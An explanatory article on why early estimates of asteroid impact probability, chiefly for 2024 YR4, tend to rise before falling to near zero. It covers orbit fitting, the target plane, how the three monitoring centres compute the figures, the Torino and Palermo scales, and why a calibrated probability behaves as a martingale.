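# Why early estimates of a catastrophe's probability often rise before they fall to near zero

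## What does an asteroid's impact probability measure?

An asteroid's impact probability is the share of its possible orbits that lead to a collision with Earth, with each orbit weighted by how well it fits the observations. Space agencies publish this figure for newly found asteroids that might hit within the next century, and revise it as new observations come in. It often rises for days or weeks and then falls to almost zero. The best-known recent case is asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres across. On 18 February 2025 NASA put its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1%, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). Six days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates the observers, put the chance at 0.004%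 in its *Final Notification* (2025).

The estimate changed over those six days because astronomers' information about the asteroid changed, not because the asteroid changed course. Whether estimates of other catastrophes, such as one caused by artificial intelligence, follow the same pattern depends on what produces it. The explanation starts with how astronomers calculate the probability of an impact.

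### From sky positions to possible orbits

A telescope image gives an asteroid's direction in the sky, which takes two numbers to describe, but not its distance. Describing its orbit takes six numbers, which give the size, shape, tilt and orientation of the ellipse and the asteroid's position on it at a given moment. Astronomers therefore need images from several nights, and each measured position has a small error. In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, Farnocchia (2025) projected how the odds for that asteroid might develop, assuming future errors of 50 thousandths of an arcsecond, or 1/72,000 of a degree. At a distance of ten million kilometres, that is a sideways error of about 2.4 kilometres.

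To turn positions into an orbit, software starts from a rough guess, computes where the asteroid should have appeared in each image, and subtracts that from where it did appear. The differences are the residuals. The software then adjusts the six numbers to make this sum as small as possible (in the simplest case, where the errors are independent of one another):

Q = Σ (residual ÷ expected error)²

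Astronomers call the orbit with the smallest Q, which fits the data best, the nominal orbit. Orbits close to it fit nearly as well, and the data don't exclude them. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley, 2021) describes the usual treatment, which is a bell-shaped probability distribution over all six numbers that peaks at the nominal orbit. An orbit whose Q exceeds the minimum by 1 has about 61% of the peak's weight, and one whose Q exceeds it by 9 has about 1%. The definition of impact probability uses these weights.

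The precision of a calculated orbit depends heavily on the observation arc, the time between the first and last observations. Fifty positions from one night cover too little of the path to show much of its curve, so they help less than a few positions spread over months. *Dozens of virtual impactor orbits eliminated* (2020) reports that 97% of the 1,004 possible impactors on NASA's risk list in April 2020 had arcs shorter than 47 days. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on two dates, which added eight months to its arc. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), this cut the uncertainty of its 2032 encounter with the Moon more than thirtyfold.

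### Why the uncertainty becomes long and thin

Small differences between the possible orbits grow over the years, spreading the asteroid's possible positions mostly along its path. A slightly larger orbit takes slightly longer to complete, so an asteroid on it falls further behind with every lap, like a slightly slower runner on a track. Errors in the tilt or shape of the orbit shift the path sideways, but they do not build up in the same way.

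The figures for asteroid 2024 YR4 in *2024 YR4* (Deen and Lam, 2026) illustrate the stretching. They are based on the orbit as astronomers knew it after the 2025 observations. At the close approach of December 2024, the patch of sky that could hold the asteroid was about eight times as long as it was wide. The ratio is about 200 to one for the approach of December 2028 and about 2,200 to one for December 2032.

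This patch is one view of the uncertainty region, the set of places where the asteroid could be at the time of the encounter, given the observations so far. To find which of those places mean a collision, astronomers project the region onto the target plane (also called the b-plane), which passes through Earth's centre, perpendicular to the asteroid's incoming path. Each possible orbit crosses this plane at one point. *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues, 2024) explains that one coordinate on the plane roughly measures how near the asteroid's orbit comes to Earth's, and the other measures how early or late the asteroid arrives. Most of the uncertainty is usually in the arrival time. Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so if the asteroid's path crosses Earth's, a difference of a few minutes in arrival time determines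 whether they collide.

The uncertainty region on the target plane is a narrow strip, sometimes hundreds of thousands of kilometres long. Earth is a disc on the same plane, which the strip may or may not cross. The disc is wider than the planet because Earth's gravity pulls in some objects that would otherwise pass by. Its radius is Earth's radius multiplied by √(1 + v²/u²), where v is Earth's escape velocity (11.2 kilometres per second) and u is the asteroid's speed of approach before Earth's gravity accelerates it. When u is 10 kilometres per second, the disc has one and a half times Earth's radius.

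A virtual impactor is a possible orbit that fits the observations and leads to a collision. Specialists often use the term for a whole cluster of such orbits that reach Earth by the same route on the same date. One asteroid can have several clusters. For the kilometre-plus asteroid 1997 XF11, *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) listed eight, with possible impacts between 2039 and 2048. The most likely had a probability of one in 50,000. Old photographs that happened to show the asteroid later eliminated all eight.

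### Who counts the collisions, and how

Three centres run the calculation independently. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has operated its Sentry system since 2002 and announced a successor, Sentry-II, in 2021. The European Space Agency (ESA) runs Aegis. NEODyS, a service that began at the University of Pisa in 1999, runs Clomon-2. The centres update their results daily as new observations come in, and Sentry and Aegis search for possible impacts over the next hundred years.

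The most direct method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws orbits at random from the bell-shaped distribution, computes how the asteroid would move on each one under the gravity of the Sun, the planets and other large bodies, and counts the collisions with Earth. If 310 of 10,000 orbits lead to a collision, the impact probability is 3.1%. But the method is slow for small probabilities. To measure a chance of one in a million, the software would have to follow several million orbits for every asteroid on the list each time new data arrived.

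Aegis saves work by exploiting the thinness of the strip. It places at least a thousand sample orbits along a single line through the direction of greatest uncertainty, from five standard deviations on one side of the nominal orbit to five on the other. It then searches between neighbouring samples for orbits that hit. Where ten or more samples in a row land on Earth's disc, Aegis adds up the weight of that stretch of the line:

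impact probability ≈ (1/√2π) Σ e^(−σ²/2) Δσ

Here σ is the distance from the nominal orbit in standard deviations, and Δσ is the spacing between samples. The sum is about 2.3% if Earth covers the stretch from 1.0 to 1.1 standard deviations, but only 0.04% if it covers the stretch from 3.0 to 3.1, because orbits that far out fit the observations much worse.

Sentry-II draws 10,000 orbits from the whole distribution, rather than from a line, and selects those that pass within about 15 million kilometres of Earth. Starting from these, it fits the orbit again to the real observations plus an invented one in which the asteroid hits Earth. If the real observations permit a collision, the fit normally settles on a colliding orbit. The software then draws many more orbits around that solution, counts the hits, and corrects for having drawn them from a region where hits are common. According to JPL's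 *NASA’s Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (2021), the smallest odds Sentry-II can reliably assess are a few chances in ten million.

All these methods depend on an assumption about how large the errors in the observations are, which is partly a matter of judgement. Several positions from one observatory on one night may share the same error, for instance, so Aegis gives each of them less weight once there are more than four. Chesley and colleagues conceded in 2002 that computed probabilities could be off by a factor of ten or more, though generally by much less, mainly because astronomers did not know the error statistics well enough. The centres now routinely compare results. In January 2025, as the figure for 2024 YR4 approached 1%, their analysts met to find out why their numbers differed, and checked the data weights, the observations they had rejected and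 the timing errors. According to Farnocchia, they accepted minor differences but agreed that all three centres' figures should cross 1% at the same time, which they did on 27 January. Even at the peak, NASA's estimate of 3.1% and ESA's of 2.8% differed by much less than either later fell.

### Two scales for ranking the risk

An impact probability doesn't measure how much damage the asteroid would do. The Torino Scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999 for communicating with the public, combines the probability with the impact's energy, which roughly reflects the asteroid's size. Its ratings are whole numbers from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (certain global catastrophe). 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. The official description of that level, in CNEOS's *Torino Scale*, adds that new observations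 will most likely return the object to level 0.

The Torino Scale gives the same score to an impact in 90 days as to one in 90 years, so specialists needed a finer measure. Chesley and colleagues proposed the Palermo Scale, which divides the impact probability by the background risk (the chance that some asteroid at least as energetic will strike between now and the date in question) and takes the base-10 logarithm of the result. A value of 0 means the threat equals the background risk, −2 means it is one hundredth as large, and +2 means it is a hundred times as large.

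### A probability about something already settled

The 3.1% impact probability for 2024 YR4 measured what observers did not yet know about its orbit. For practical purposes, whether it would hit Earth in 2032 was already settled on the night of its discovery. Asteroids follow the laws of motion closely, and JPL calls them "extremely predictable". A few small forces are hard to model, such as the faint push an asteroid gets as its sun-warmed surface gives off heat, but they matter little over a few years.

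For comparison, suppose that in some town it rains on 20 of every 100 days in June. Before opening the curtains, a resident should give rain today a 20% chance. This is the prior, the probability of a claim before considering a piece of evidence. The resident then looks out and sees dark clouds. If dark clouds appear on 16 of the 20 rainy mornings and on 16 of the 80 dry ones, rain follows on 16 of 32 dark mornings, so the chance is now 50%. This is the posterior, the probability after considering the evidence. Neither a wet day nor a dry one would show that 50% was a mistake. A fair test of the forecasts needs many days. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on half of the days given a 50% chance, on a fifth of those given 20%, and so on.

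Astronomers update an asteroid's impact probability each night by combining the previous night's estimate with new observations. NASA's 3.1% and later 0.004% are consistent because the second estimate included six more days of data. A perfectly calibrated method could have produced both.

Too few asteroids have reached such levels to check whether the method is calibrated there. Only two, 2024 YR4 and Apophis, have ever reached level 3 or higher on the Torino Scale. Apophis, the larger of the two, came close to 3% in late 2004. Two cases cannot show whether one in a hundred asteroids given a 1% chance would hit, and more cases will accumulate slowly. Farnocchia estimates that objects the size of 2024 YR4 strike Earth about once every 5,000 years. If the estimates are calibrated, about a hundred asteroids should reach 1% for each one that hits, so he calls a 1% estimate for an object of this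 size a one-in-50-year event.

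## Why does the number rise when the asteroid is going to miss?

Nearly all asteroids that reach an impact probability of 1% should miss Earth. Many start much lower (2024 YR4 started at about 0.05%), so their probabilities rise even though no collision is coming. The rise results from the way new observations shrink the uncertainty region and doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake.

### Earth on a shrinking strip

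Suppose an asteroid could be anywhere along a strip 1,600,000 kilometres long, with every position equally likely, and Earth's disc covers 16,000 kilometres of the strip. The impact probability is 1%. A week of new observations then rules out half of the strip. If Earth lies in the remaining half, it covers 16,000 of 800,000 kilometres, and the probability rises to 2%. Another halving that leaves Earth in the strip raises it to 4%. If the next week's observations rule out the half that contains Earth, the probability drops to zero.

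In the first two weeks, the observations ruled out 1,200,000 kilometres of possible positions, all of which would have led to a miss. They ruled out none of the positions that would lead to a collision, so those made up a larger share of what was left.

On 18 February 2025, the day its figure for 2024 YR4 reached 2.8%, ESA (2025) called the rise "an expected result", because Earth "fills up a larger fraction of our shrinking uncertainty region". *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) had already attributed the early increase to the region shrinking while some of the virtual impactors stay inside it. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that on 22 January 2025, when the three centres' figures for the asteroid were still below 1%, Paul Chodas, who directs JPL's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, noted that the probability could reach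 4% or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

The strip with equally likely positions correctly shows the probability rising, but in that model it keeps doubling until it vanishes. Real figures flatten out first and then fall rapidly, as ESA's *How asteroids go from threat to no sweat* (2022) describes. To reproduce that, the model must give positions near the best estimate more weight than positions far from it.

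### A formula with a peak

A working model needs only three lengths, all measured along the strip. W is the width of the collision zone, which is the part of the strip that Earth's disc covers. The distance d runs from the centre of that zone to the best estimate of the asteroid's position. The standard error s measures the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the true position lies within one standard error of the best estimate about 68% of the time.

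The impact probability is the area under the bell curve above the collision zone. If W is small compared with s, the curve is almost level across the zone, and the area is close to the curve's height there multiplied by W:

P = W/(s√(2π)) · exp(−d²/(2s²))

Farnocchia, Fenucci and colleagues (2026), analysts from all three monitoring centres, use this approximation in *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* to explain how that asteroid's figures changed.

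The formula multiplies two factors, one that rises as the data improve and one that falls. The first, the concentration factor, is W/(s√(2π)), the probability of impact if the best estimate lay exactly on the centre of the collision zone. It doubles whenever s halves, because the same total probability is packed into a shorter stretch of the strip. The second, the distance factor, is the exponential, a number between 0 and 1 that lowers the result according to how many standard errors separate Earth from the best estimate. It falls as s shrinks, because a fixed distance in kilometres becomes a larger number of standard errors.

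Which factor has the larger effect depends on how s compares with d. Suppose d stays fixed while s is halved repeatedly, starting from 4d. At s = 4d, the distance factor is 0.97, so Earth's distance from the best estimate hardly matters. Halving s to 2d doubles the concentration factor and lowers the distance factor only to 0.88, so P rises by 82%. Halving s again, to d, lowers the distance factor to 0.61, and P rises by 37%. After that P falls. Reducing s to d/2 cuts P by more than half, and reducing s to d/4 divides it by another 200. Steady improvement in the data therefore makes P rise slowly, level off and then drop suddenly.

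Calculus gives the exact turning point. The rate at which P changes with s is

dP/ds = (P/s)(d²/s² − 1)

which is zero when s = d. Putting s = d back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

P(peak) = W/(d√(2πe)) ≈ 0.242 · W/d

A smaller standard error raises the impact probability while Earth is within one standard error of the best estimate, and lowers it once Earth is further away than that. If an asteroid will miss by half the distance, its probability peaks twice as high, and later, when the standard error has also halved. No one can predict the peak, as Farnocchia and colleagues point out, because no one knows the miss distance in advance.

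The centres' results for 8 January 2025 show how strongly the impact probability depends on d/s. Sentry put the probability for 2024 YR4 at 0.13%, NEODyS at 0.037% and Aegis at 0.026%, mainly because the teams assumed different errors for the observations. A collision lay one standard error from the best estimate in Sentry's solution and nearly two in the others. The distance factor is 0.61 at one standard error and 0.14 at two, which alone explains most of the fivefold difference if the centres' values of s were similar. Sentry's figure rose steadily through January, while those of Aegis and NEODyS fell far enough early in the month to return the asteroid to level 0 on the Torino Scale, then rose sharply. All three predictions were statistically consistent with one another and with the path the asteroid was later found to be on.

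### The Moon as a worked example

The formula is easiest to check for a lunar impact, because astronomers have published all the inputs and later learned whether the asteroid would hit. As the uncertainty region for December 2032 shrank away from Earth, it closed in on the Moon. The probability of a lunar impact rose from a little over 0.1% on 22 January 2025 to 4.3% by May, when the asteroid faded from view.

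*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* gives the positions along the strip, measured from Earth's centre, with negative numbers for the side on which the Moon will be. The best estimate in May 2025 was −269,000 kilometres, with a standard error of 23,000. An asteroid that crossed the plane anywhere between −260,500 and −257,870 kilometres would hit the Moon. Therefore:

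- W = 260,500 − 257,870 = 2,630 km
- centre of the collision zone = −259,185 km
- d = 269,000 − 259,185 = 9,815 km
- s = 23,000 km

The concentration factor is 2,630/(23,000 × 2.507), or 4.56%, and the distance factor is exp(−0.091), or 0.913. Their product is 4.2%. Farnocchia and colleagues got their 4.3% by Monte Carlo simulation.

The Moon was then only 0.43 standard errors from the best estimate, so if the error had shrunk gradually while the best estimate stayed the same, the probability of a lunar impact would have risen to about 6.5% before falling. Nobody saw this rise because the next data arrived all at once. The James Webb Space Telescope's observations of 18 and 26 February 2026 cut the standard error from 23,000 to 720 kilometres and moved the best estimate to −280,610 kilometres. The near edge of the lunar zone was now 20,110 kilometres from the best estimate, or about 28 standard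 errors. On a bell curve, the chance of an error that large is less than one in 10¹⁶⁰. That figure has no practical meaning, since a fault in the assumptions is far more likely, but even with a standard error five times larger, the probability of a lunar impact would be below one in ten million.

NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 kilometres above the lunar surface. The best estimate had moved by 11,610 kilometres, an unremarkable correction of half the old standard error. A similar correction in the other direction would have put the best estimate in the middle of the lunar zone. With a standard error of 720 kilometres, the probability of a lunar impact would then have risen from about 4% to 93%.

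### How gravity widens the target

For Earth, W is larger than the planet's diameter, because gravity widens the disc on the target plane. The formula for the widening follows from the path of an asteroid that just grazes the surface. Far away it moves at speed u along a line that would pass Earth's centre at a distance b if there were no gravity. On the way in it speeds up, and conservation of energy fixes its speed w at the surface: w² = u² + v², where v is Earth's escape velocity. Conservation of angular momentum requires b·u to equal R·w, where R is Earth's radius. Together they give

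b = R · w/u = R√(1 + v²/u²)

Any asteroid aimed closer to the centre than b will hit. Gravity has less time to bend the path of a fast asteroid, so at 30 kilometres per second b is only 7% larger than R. The small asteroid 2000 SG344 approaches at just 1.4 kilometres per second, according to Roa and colleagues. At that speed, b is eight times R.

2024 YR4 would have struck at 17.3 kilometres per second. Its speed far from Earth is therefore √(17.3² − 11.2²), or about 13.2 kilometres per second, and b is 6,378 × 17.3/13.2, or about 8,360 kilometres. If the strip crosses the middle of the disc, W is twice that, about 16,700 kilometres. Earth's actual diameter is 12,756 kilometres, so gravity raised every impact probability for this asteroid by nearly a third.

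According to Webb's measurement, the asteroid will cross the target plane about 280,610 kilometres from Earth's centre along the strip. With that distance as d, the formula predicts a peak probability of 0.242 × 16,700/280,610, or 1.4%. The actual probability peaked at 3.1%.

### Why 2024 YR4 climbed higher than that

The prediction of 1.4% comes from fixing d at its true value from the start. In January and February 2025, astronomers had only a best estimate of d, which changed with each batch of observations. For several weeks, the estimated path passed much closer to Earth than the asteroid's actual path.

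On 27 January, when all three centres' figures first exceeded 1%, Sentry's best estimate had the asteroid passing 6,900 kilometres from Earth's centre, almost exactly at the surface. By 18 February the estimated distance was 120,000 kilometres, with a standard error of 153,000. Those two values and a W of 16,700 kilometres give 3.2%, close to the 3.1% that NASA published. If the best estimate had already been the later 280,610 kilometres, the same standard error would have given 0.8%. The probability reached its record because the best estimate was about 160,000 kilometres too close to Earth when the uncertainty had become small enough for that error to raise the probability.

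That error was 1.05 standard errors, which is ordinary, because the true position should lie more than one standard error from the best estimate about a third of the time. In late January the best estimate had been even further from the true position in kilometres, but this affected the impact probability less because the bell curve was so wide. A probability of 1.2% with Earth at the centre of the curve implies a standard error of about 550,000 kilometres. Moving the best estimate to its later position without narrowing the curve would have lowered the probability only to about 1.1%.

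The probability began to fall when the best estimate moved farther from Earth. The data reported on 19 February reduced the standard error from 153,000 to 126,000 kilometres and increased the estimated miss distance from 120,000 to 200,000 kilometres. The smaller error alone would have raised the formula's result from 3.2% to 3.4%, because Earth was still within one standard error of the best estimate. The larger miss distance lowered the result to 1.5%, which matches Sentry's published figure. Earth was now 1.6 standard errors from the best estimate, past the turning point, and from then on each reduction in the error also lowered the probability. ESA's figure, which had halved to 1.4%, soon reached 0.16%. ESA (2025) reported on 21 February that Earth was at the edge of the shrinking region.

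The shrinking strip, and Earth's eventual position outside it, explain the weeks of increase and the steep collapse, but the date and height of the peak also depended on which way the best estimate happened to move. Farnocchia and colleagues plotted Sentry's results against the curves for fixed miss distances, and noted that noise in the observations always makes the match imperfect. The noise also tends to make peaks higher, because a peak is the highest of many daily figures and is likely to fall on a day when errors have moved the best estimate towards Earth.

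### A hit, a near miss and a wide miss

The table below gives the impact probability on three possible paths as the standard error shrinks, using 2024 YR4's W of 16,700 kilometres. The best estimate stays fixed on the true path, which passes through Earth's centre for the hit, 50,000 kilometres from it for the near miss, and 1,500,000 kilometres from it for the wide miss. The values are exact areas under the bell curve, because the short formula fails once s is no longer large compared with W. At a standard error of 5,000 kilometres, it would give the hit a probability of 133%. A zero means less than one in a trillion.

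| Standard error s (km) | Hit | Near miss | Wide miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.22% |
| 500,000 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.015% |
| 200,000 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 6.7% | 5.9% | 0 |
| 50,000 | 13% | 8.1% | 0 |
| 20,000 | 32% | 1.7% | 0 |
| 5,000 | 91% | 0 | 0 |

The wide miss has no visible rise because Earth is already 1.5 standard errors from the best estimate in the first row. The probability would have risen earlier, when the error was larger, but there may have been too few observations then to compute an orbit. Most new asteroids on the risk lists behave like this. Borzych reports that asteroids reach level 1 on the Torino Scale two or three times a year and that further observations generally return them to level 0 quickly. A recent example from lower down the list, 2026 WM3, has one possible impact, in 2045. It joined ESA's list at the end of November 2026,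 and its probability had begun to decrease before the month ended, according to ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). Few such cases reach the news, so the public mostly hears about asteroids whose probabilities rise.

For most of the climb, an asteroid that will hit is almost impossible to tell apart from one that will narrowly miss. As the standard error falls from 1,000,000 to 200,000 kilometres, the impact probability rises about fivefold in both cases, and the two figures end up a tenth of a percentage point apart. The rise is evidence that the asteroid will pass fairly close to Earth, because it rules out the wide misses, but it barely helps distinguish a pass at 50,000 kilometres from a collision. The strip also has much more room for near misses than for hits. On 18 February 2025, the stretch within one standard error of the best estimate was 306,000 kilometres long, and Earth's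 disc covered 16,700 kilometres of it. A climb therefore usually ends in a fall, although the rises and falls cancel out when averaged over all the possible paths, including the rare hits.

Astronomers can estimate in advance how likely the impact probability is to follow different paths. They draw possible orbits at random from the uncertainty region, simulate the observations telescopes would make if each orbit were the true one, and recompute the probability as those observations arrive. In the simulations Farnocchia presented on 4 February 2025, the probability rose above 20% on the worst path, but the most likely outcome was a drop below 0.1%. Farnocchia and colleagues show ten such paths starting from the peak on 18 February. On seven, the probability fell well below 1% with observations that ground-based telescopes could make by early April. On one, it stayed above 1% until Webb's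 observations in May. On the other two, it rose above 10%.

The formula gives a share similar to two out of ten, even though the impact probability was 3.1%. The peak exceeds 10% only if the asteroid passes within about 40,000 kilometres of Earth's centre, and the bell curve for that day gives this a 15% chance. Most of those close passes would still be misses. If the asteroid had passed at 30,000 kilometres, lower than the orbits of television satellites, the published figure would have risen to about 13% before falling.

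## If a fall is expected, why not lower the estimate at once?

Astronomers said in advance that the impact probability for 2024 YR4 would probably rise and then fall to zero. On 29 January 2025, when it was 1.2%, ESA (2025) said that such probabilities often rise at first and then drop quickly to zero. On 6 February, when it was 1.8%, ESA again expected it to change, "first rising and then falling". ESA's Juan Cano predicted that it would increase "until the moment when the Earth falls out of that uncertainty region", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Astronomers Raise Odds of Asteroid Impact in 2032 to 2.3 Percent*.

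These forecasts make the published figure of 1.2% look wrong. If ESA's experts were confident that the estimate would end at zero, they seem to have known something it left out, and they could have published a lower number at once. By the same reasoning, if they expected the estimate to rise first, they could have published a higher one.

### The expected fall is already in the number

The same ESA announcement of 29 January put the asteroid's chance of passing safely at almost 99%. With enough data, the estimated probability of impact goes to zero if the asteroid will miss and to 100% if it will hit. A 1.2% chance of impact therefore means a 98.8% chance that the estimate will end at zero. ESA's forecast that the estimate would fall restated that 98.8% chance, so it was no reason to lower the estimate.

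An impact probability is the average of the possible final values, each weighted by its chance. Here that was 98.8% × 0 + 1.2% × 100% = 1.2%, even though the most likely final value was zero. An agency that published the most likely final value instead would report zero for every asteroid with an impact probability below 50%, including the ones that were going to hit.

The same reasoning covers a single night. Let H be the claim that the asteroid will hit, let E be some result that tonight's observations might bring, and let P(H | E) be the probability of H given E. Then:

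P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E)

The right-hand side of the second line is the average of tomorrow's two possible estimates, each weighted by how likely it is to occur. Today's estimate therefore equals the expected value of tomorrow's. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since applied it to beliefs about AI risk.

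The astronomers are in the same position as the resident who wonders about rain before opening the curtains. On the 32 mornings in 100 that are dark, the resident's estimate rises from 20% to 50%. On the other 68, of which four turn out rainy, it falls to about 6%. The resident therefore knows in advance that the estimate will probably fall. But the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 20% (0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9%). Anyone who lowered the estimate to 6% before looking would be estimating too low on the dark mornings.

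A likely small change in one direction can balance an unlikely large change in the other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who is very confident in a theory. Each successful prediction raises that confidence only slightly, because it was already high, while a failed prediction lowers it a lot. For an asteroid that might hit, the frequent small changes are increases and the rare large change is a drop to zero.

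A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value, given everything known now, always equals its present value. An impact probability is a martingale only if each estimate is right given all the information available at the time, including earlier estimates. This is a strict form of calibration, which *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) explains for live forecasts of sports results. Suppose that asteroids given a 1% chance of impact hit once in 100 cases overall, but twice as often after a week of rising estimates as after a week of falling ones. The estimates would pass an ordinary calibration test, but anyone who looked at the past week could improve on them.

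Astronomers should lower an estimate at once if the average later change, including the rare hits, is downward. A record of many falls to zero doesn't show that the average is downward, because a calibrated system also produces many falls to zero.

In *Low-flying rocks*, written when the probability for 2024 YR4 stood at 3.1%, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2025) expected it to keep rising for a while and then plunge to zero, though it might instead go to 100%. As time passes, the estimate reaches zero in a growing share of possible futures. The average over all futures cannot change, so the estimate must rise in the rest. If it starts at 1% and has dropped to zero in half of the futures, it must average 2% in the other half. Lumley later updated the post twice, with figures of 0.36% and 0.0022%.

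### Sixty-four positions

Suppose an asteroid is equally likely to be in any of 64 positions, one of which leads to a collision. The impact probability is 1/64, or 1.56%. Each night's observations rule out half of the remaining positions. The colliding position has an even chance of remaining after the first night. If it does, the probability doubles to 3.1%. Otherwise it drops to zero. The average of these two outcomes is 1.56%, as the rule requires.

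Now imagine 64 asteroids, one for each position, so that 63 will miss. The table follows them for six nights.

| Nights of observation | Impact probability if a hit is still possible | Misses still on the list | Average probability over all 63 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56% | 63 | 1.56% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 31 | 1.54% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 15 | 1.49% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7 | 1.39% |
| 4 | 25% | 3 | 1.19% |
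| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.79% |
| 6 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

For 32 of the 63 asteroids that miss, the estimate drops to zero on the first night. For another 16 it rises once before it drops, and for eight it rises twice. For one it reaches 50%, and until the sixth night nothing distinguishes that asteroid from the one that will hit.

In this version, the probability is no more likely to rise than to fall on the first night. A rise becomes likely when each night's observations rule out less. If the possible positions form a continuous strip and the first night rules out only a tenth of it, the collision zone has a 90% chance of remaining possible, in which case the probability rises from 1.56% to 1.74%. A 90% chance of gaining 0.17 percentage points exactly balances a 10% chance of losing 1.56. If every night is like this one, the chance of seven rises in a row is 48%, and they would bring the probability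 to 3.3%.

Real observations often come in small instalments like this. For example, the data reported on 19 February 2025 reduced the standard error for 2024 YR4 by 18%. ESA could therefore expect the estimate to rise at the next update and still have no reason to change the current figure.

The last column of the table shows something less obvious. Although nearly half of the misses rise on the first night, the average over all the misses falls from the start. It also falls when each night rules out only a tenth of the strip and 90% of the misses rise, though on the first night the fall is tiny, from 1.5625% to 1.5597%. If p is the present estimate and P is a later one, then for any calibrated estimate:

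E[P | miss] = E[P(1 − P)]/(1 − p) = p − Var(P)/(1 − p)

The first step weights each later estimate P by 1 − P, the share of asteroids with that estimate that miss. The variance, Var(P), is the average squared distance between P and p, so it is never negative. The average estimate over the misses therefore cannot exceed the starting value, and it is lower whenever the observations provide any information about whether the asteroid will hit.

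Francetich and Kreps (2014) proved in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that, in general, the expected posterior probability of the true state is never below its prior probability. In their example, Alice gives a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show five spots on one throw in five instead of one in six. If the die is loaded, her first throw still has an 80% chance of showing another number, which lowers her estimate to 9.6%, away from the truth. A five raises it to 11.8%, so her expected estimate after one throw is 10.06%. The economists and statisticians whom Francetich and Kreps asked about the result didn't know it, although I. J. Good had published a stronger version in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing.

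An asteroid that will miss is like Alice's die. Its impact probability will often rise at first, even though the average probability over all such asteroids falls.

But the expected fall is an average over all possible misses. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, warn that it can become an expected rise for someone who knows more than the outcome. Someone who knew only that 2024 YR4 would miss should have expected the published figure to fall, while someone who knew it would miss by 50,000 kilometres should have expected a substantial rise first.

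Nobody has such knowledge at the time, so a forecaster cannot use the downward average over misses. Election betting shows the same difference between foresight and hindsight. *Modeling Information Incorporation in Markets, with Application to Detecting and Explaining Events* (2013) examines 22 political betting markets in which the price of a bet on a candidate served as the probability of winning. It reports that rises and falls of a given size on a logarithmic scale of odds were almost equally common, yet prices tended to move towards the eventual winner. Traders could not have used that trend, because it became visible only once the results were in.

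### How high the number is likely to climb

The conservation rule also limits how often an estimate can reach a given height. Suppose that 10,000 asteroids each have an impact probability of 1.3%, so that about 130 will hit. Some of them later reach 3.1%. If the estimates are calibrated, at least 3.1% of the asteroids that reach that level must hit, and there are only 130 hits to go round. So at most 130/0.031, or about 4,200, can ever get there, which is 42% of the total. In general:

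chance of ever reaching x, starting from p ≤ p/x

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved a more general inequality in 1939. The short proof in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) uses a theorem of Joseph Doob's about when to stop watching a martingale. Under this theorem, the expected value on stopping is still the starting value, whether an observer stops as soon as the figure reaches 3.1% or follows any other rule that uses only what has happened so far.

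According to this bound, a calibrated estimate has at most an even chance of ever doubling. ESA could therefore predict on 6 February that the 1.8% estimate would probably rise, but no one could have said that it would probably reach 3.6%. When the asteroid's first estimate was about 0.05%, the chance that it would ever reach 3.1% was at most 1.6%. Such a climb was unlikely for this asteroid, but it was much less unlikely that at least one of the many asteroids on the list would have one. Once the estimate was at 3.1%, the chance that it would go on to reach 10% was at most 31%. It reached 10% in two of the ten futures that Farnocchia and colleagues simulated from the peak.

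The true chance is often lower than the bound because estimates move in steps. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the bound is exact for certain quantities that move continuously, while a quantity that moves in jumps usually overshoots the level. With 64 positions, halved each night, the impact probability reaches 25% in four cases out of 64, exactly as often as the bound allows. It passes 10% by jumping from 6.3% to 12.5%, which happens in eight cases out of 64, or 12.5%, below the 15.6% bound for that level.

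People usually judge a peak after they know the outcome, which makes it look more like a mistake than it was. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner describe a November 2019 basketball game that the Chicago Bulls lost after ESPN had given them a 96.9% chance of winning. At that point, the forecast implied a 3.1% chance of losing. But a commentator who later picks out a losing team and searches the game for its best moment needs to know how often losers reach such a peak. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner calculate that, if forecasts move continuously and neither team starts above 90%, the eventual loser should have had a 90% chance of winning at some point in about 11% of games.

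Their formula for a single event that does not happen puts the chance that its estimate ever reached x at no more than

p(1 − x)/((1 − p)x)

Among asteroids that have an estimated 1.3% chance of impact and eventually miss, up to 41% could see that estimate reach 3.1% first. This is almost the same as the 42% for all asteroids that start at 1.3%, since nearly all of them miss. A peak of 3.1% followed by a safe pass is therefore no evidence that the 3.1% was too high.

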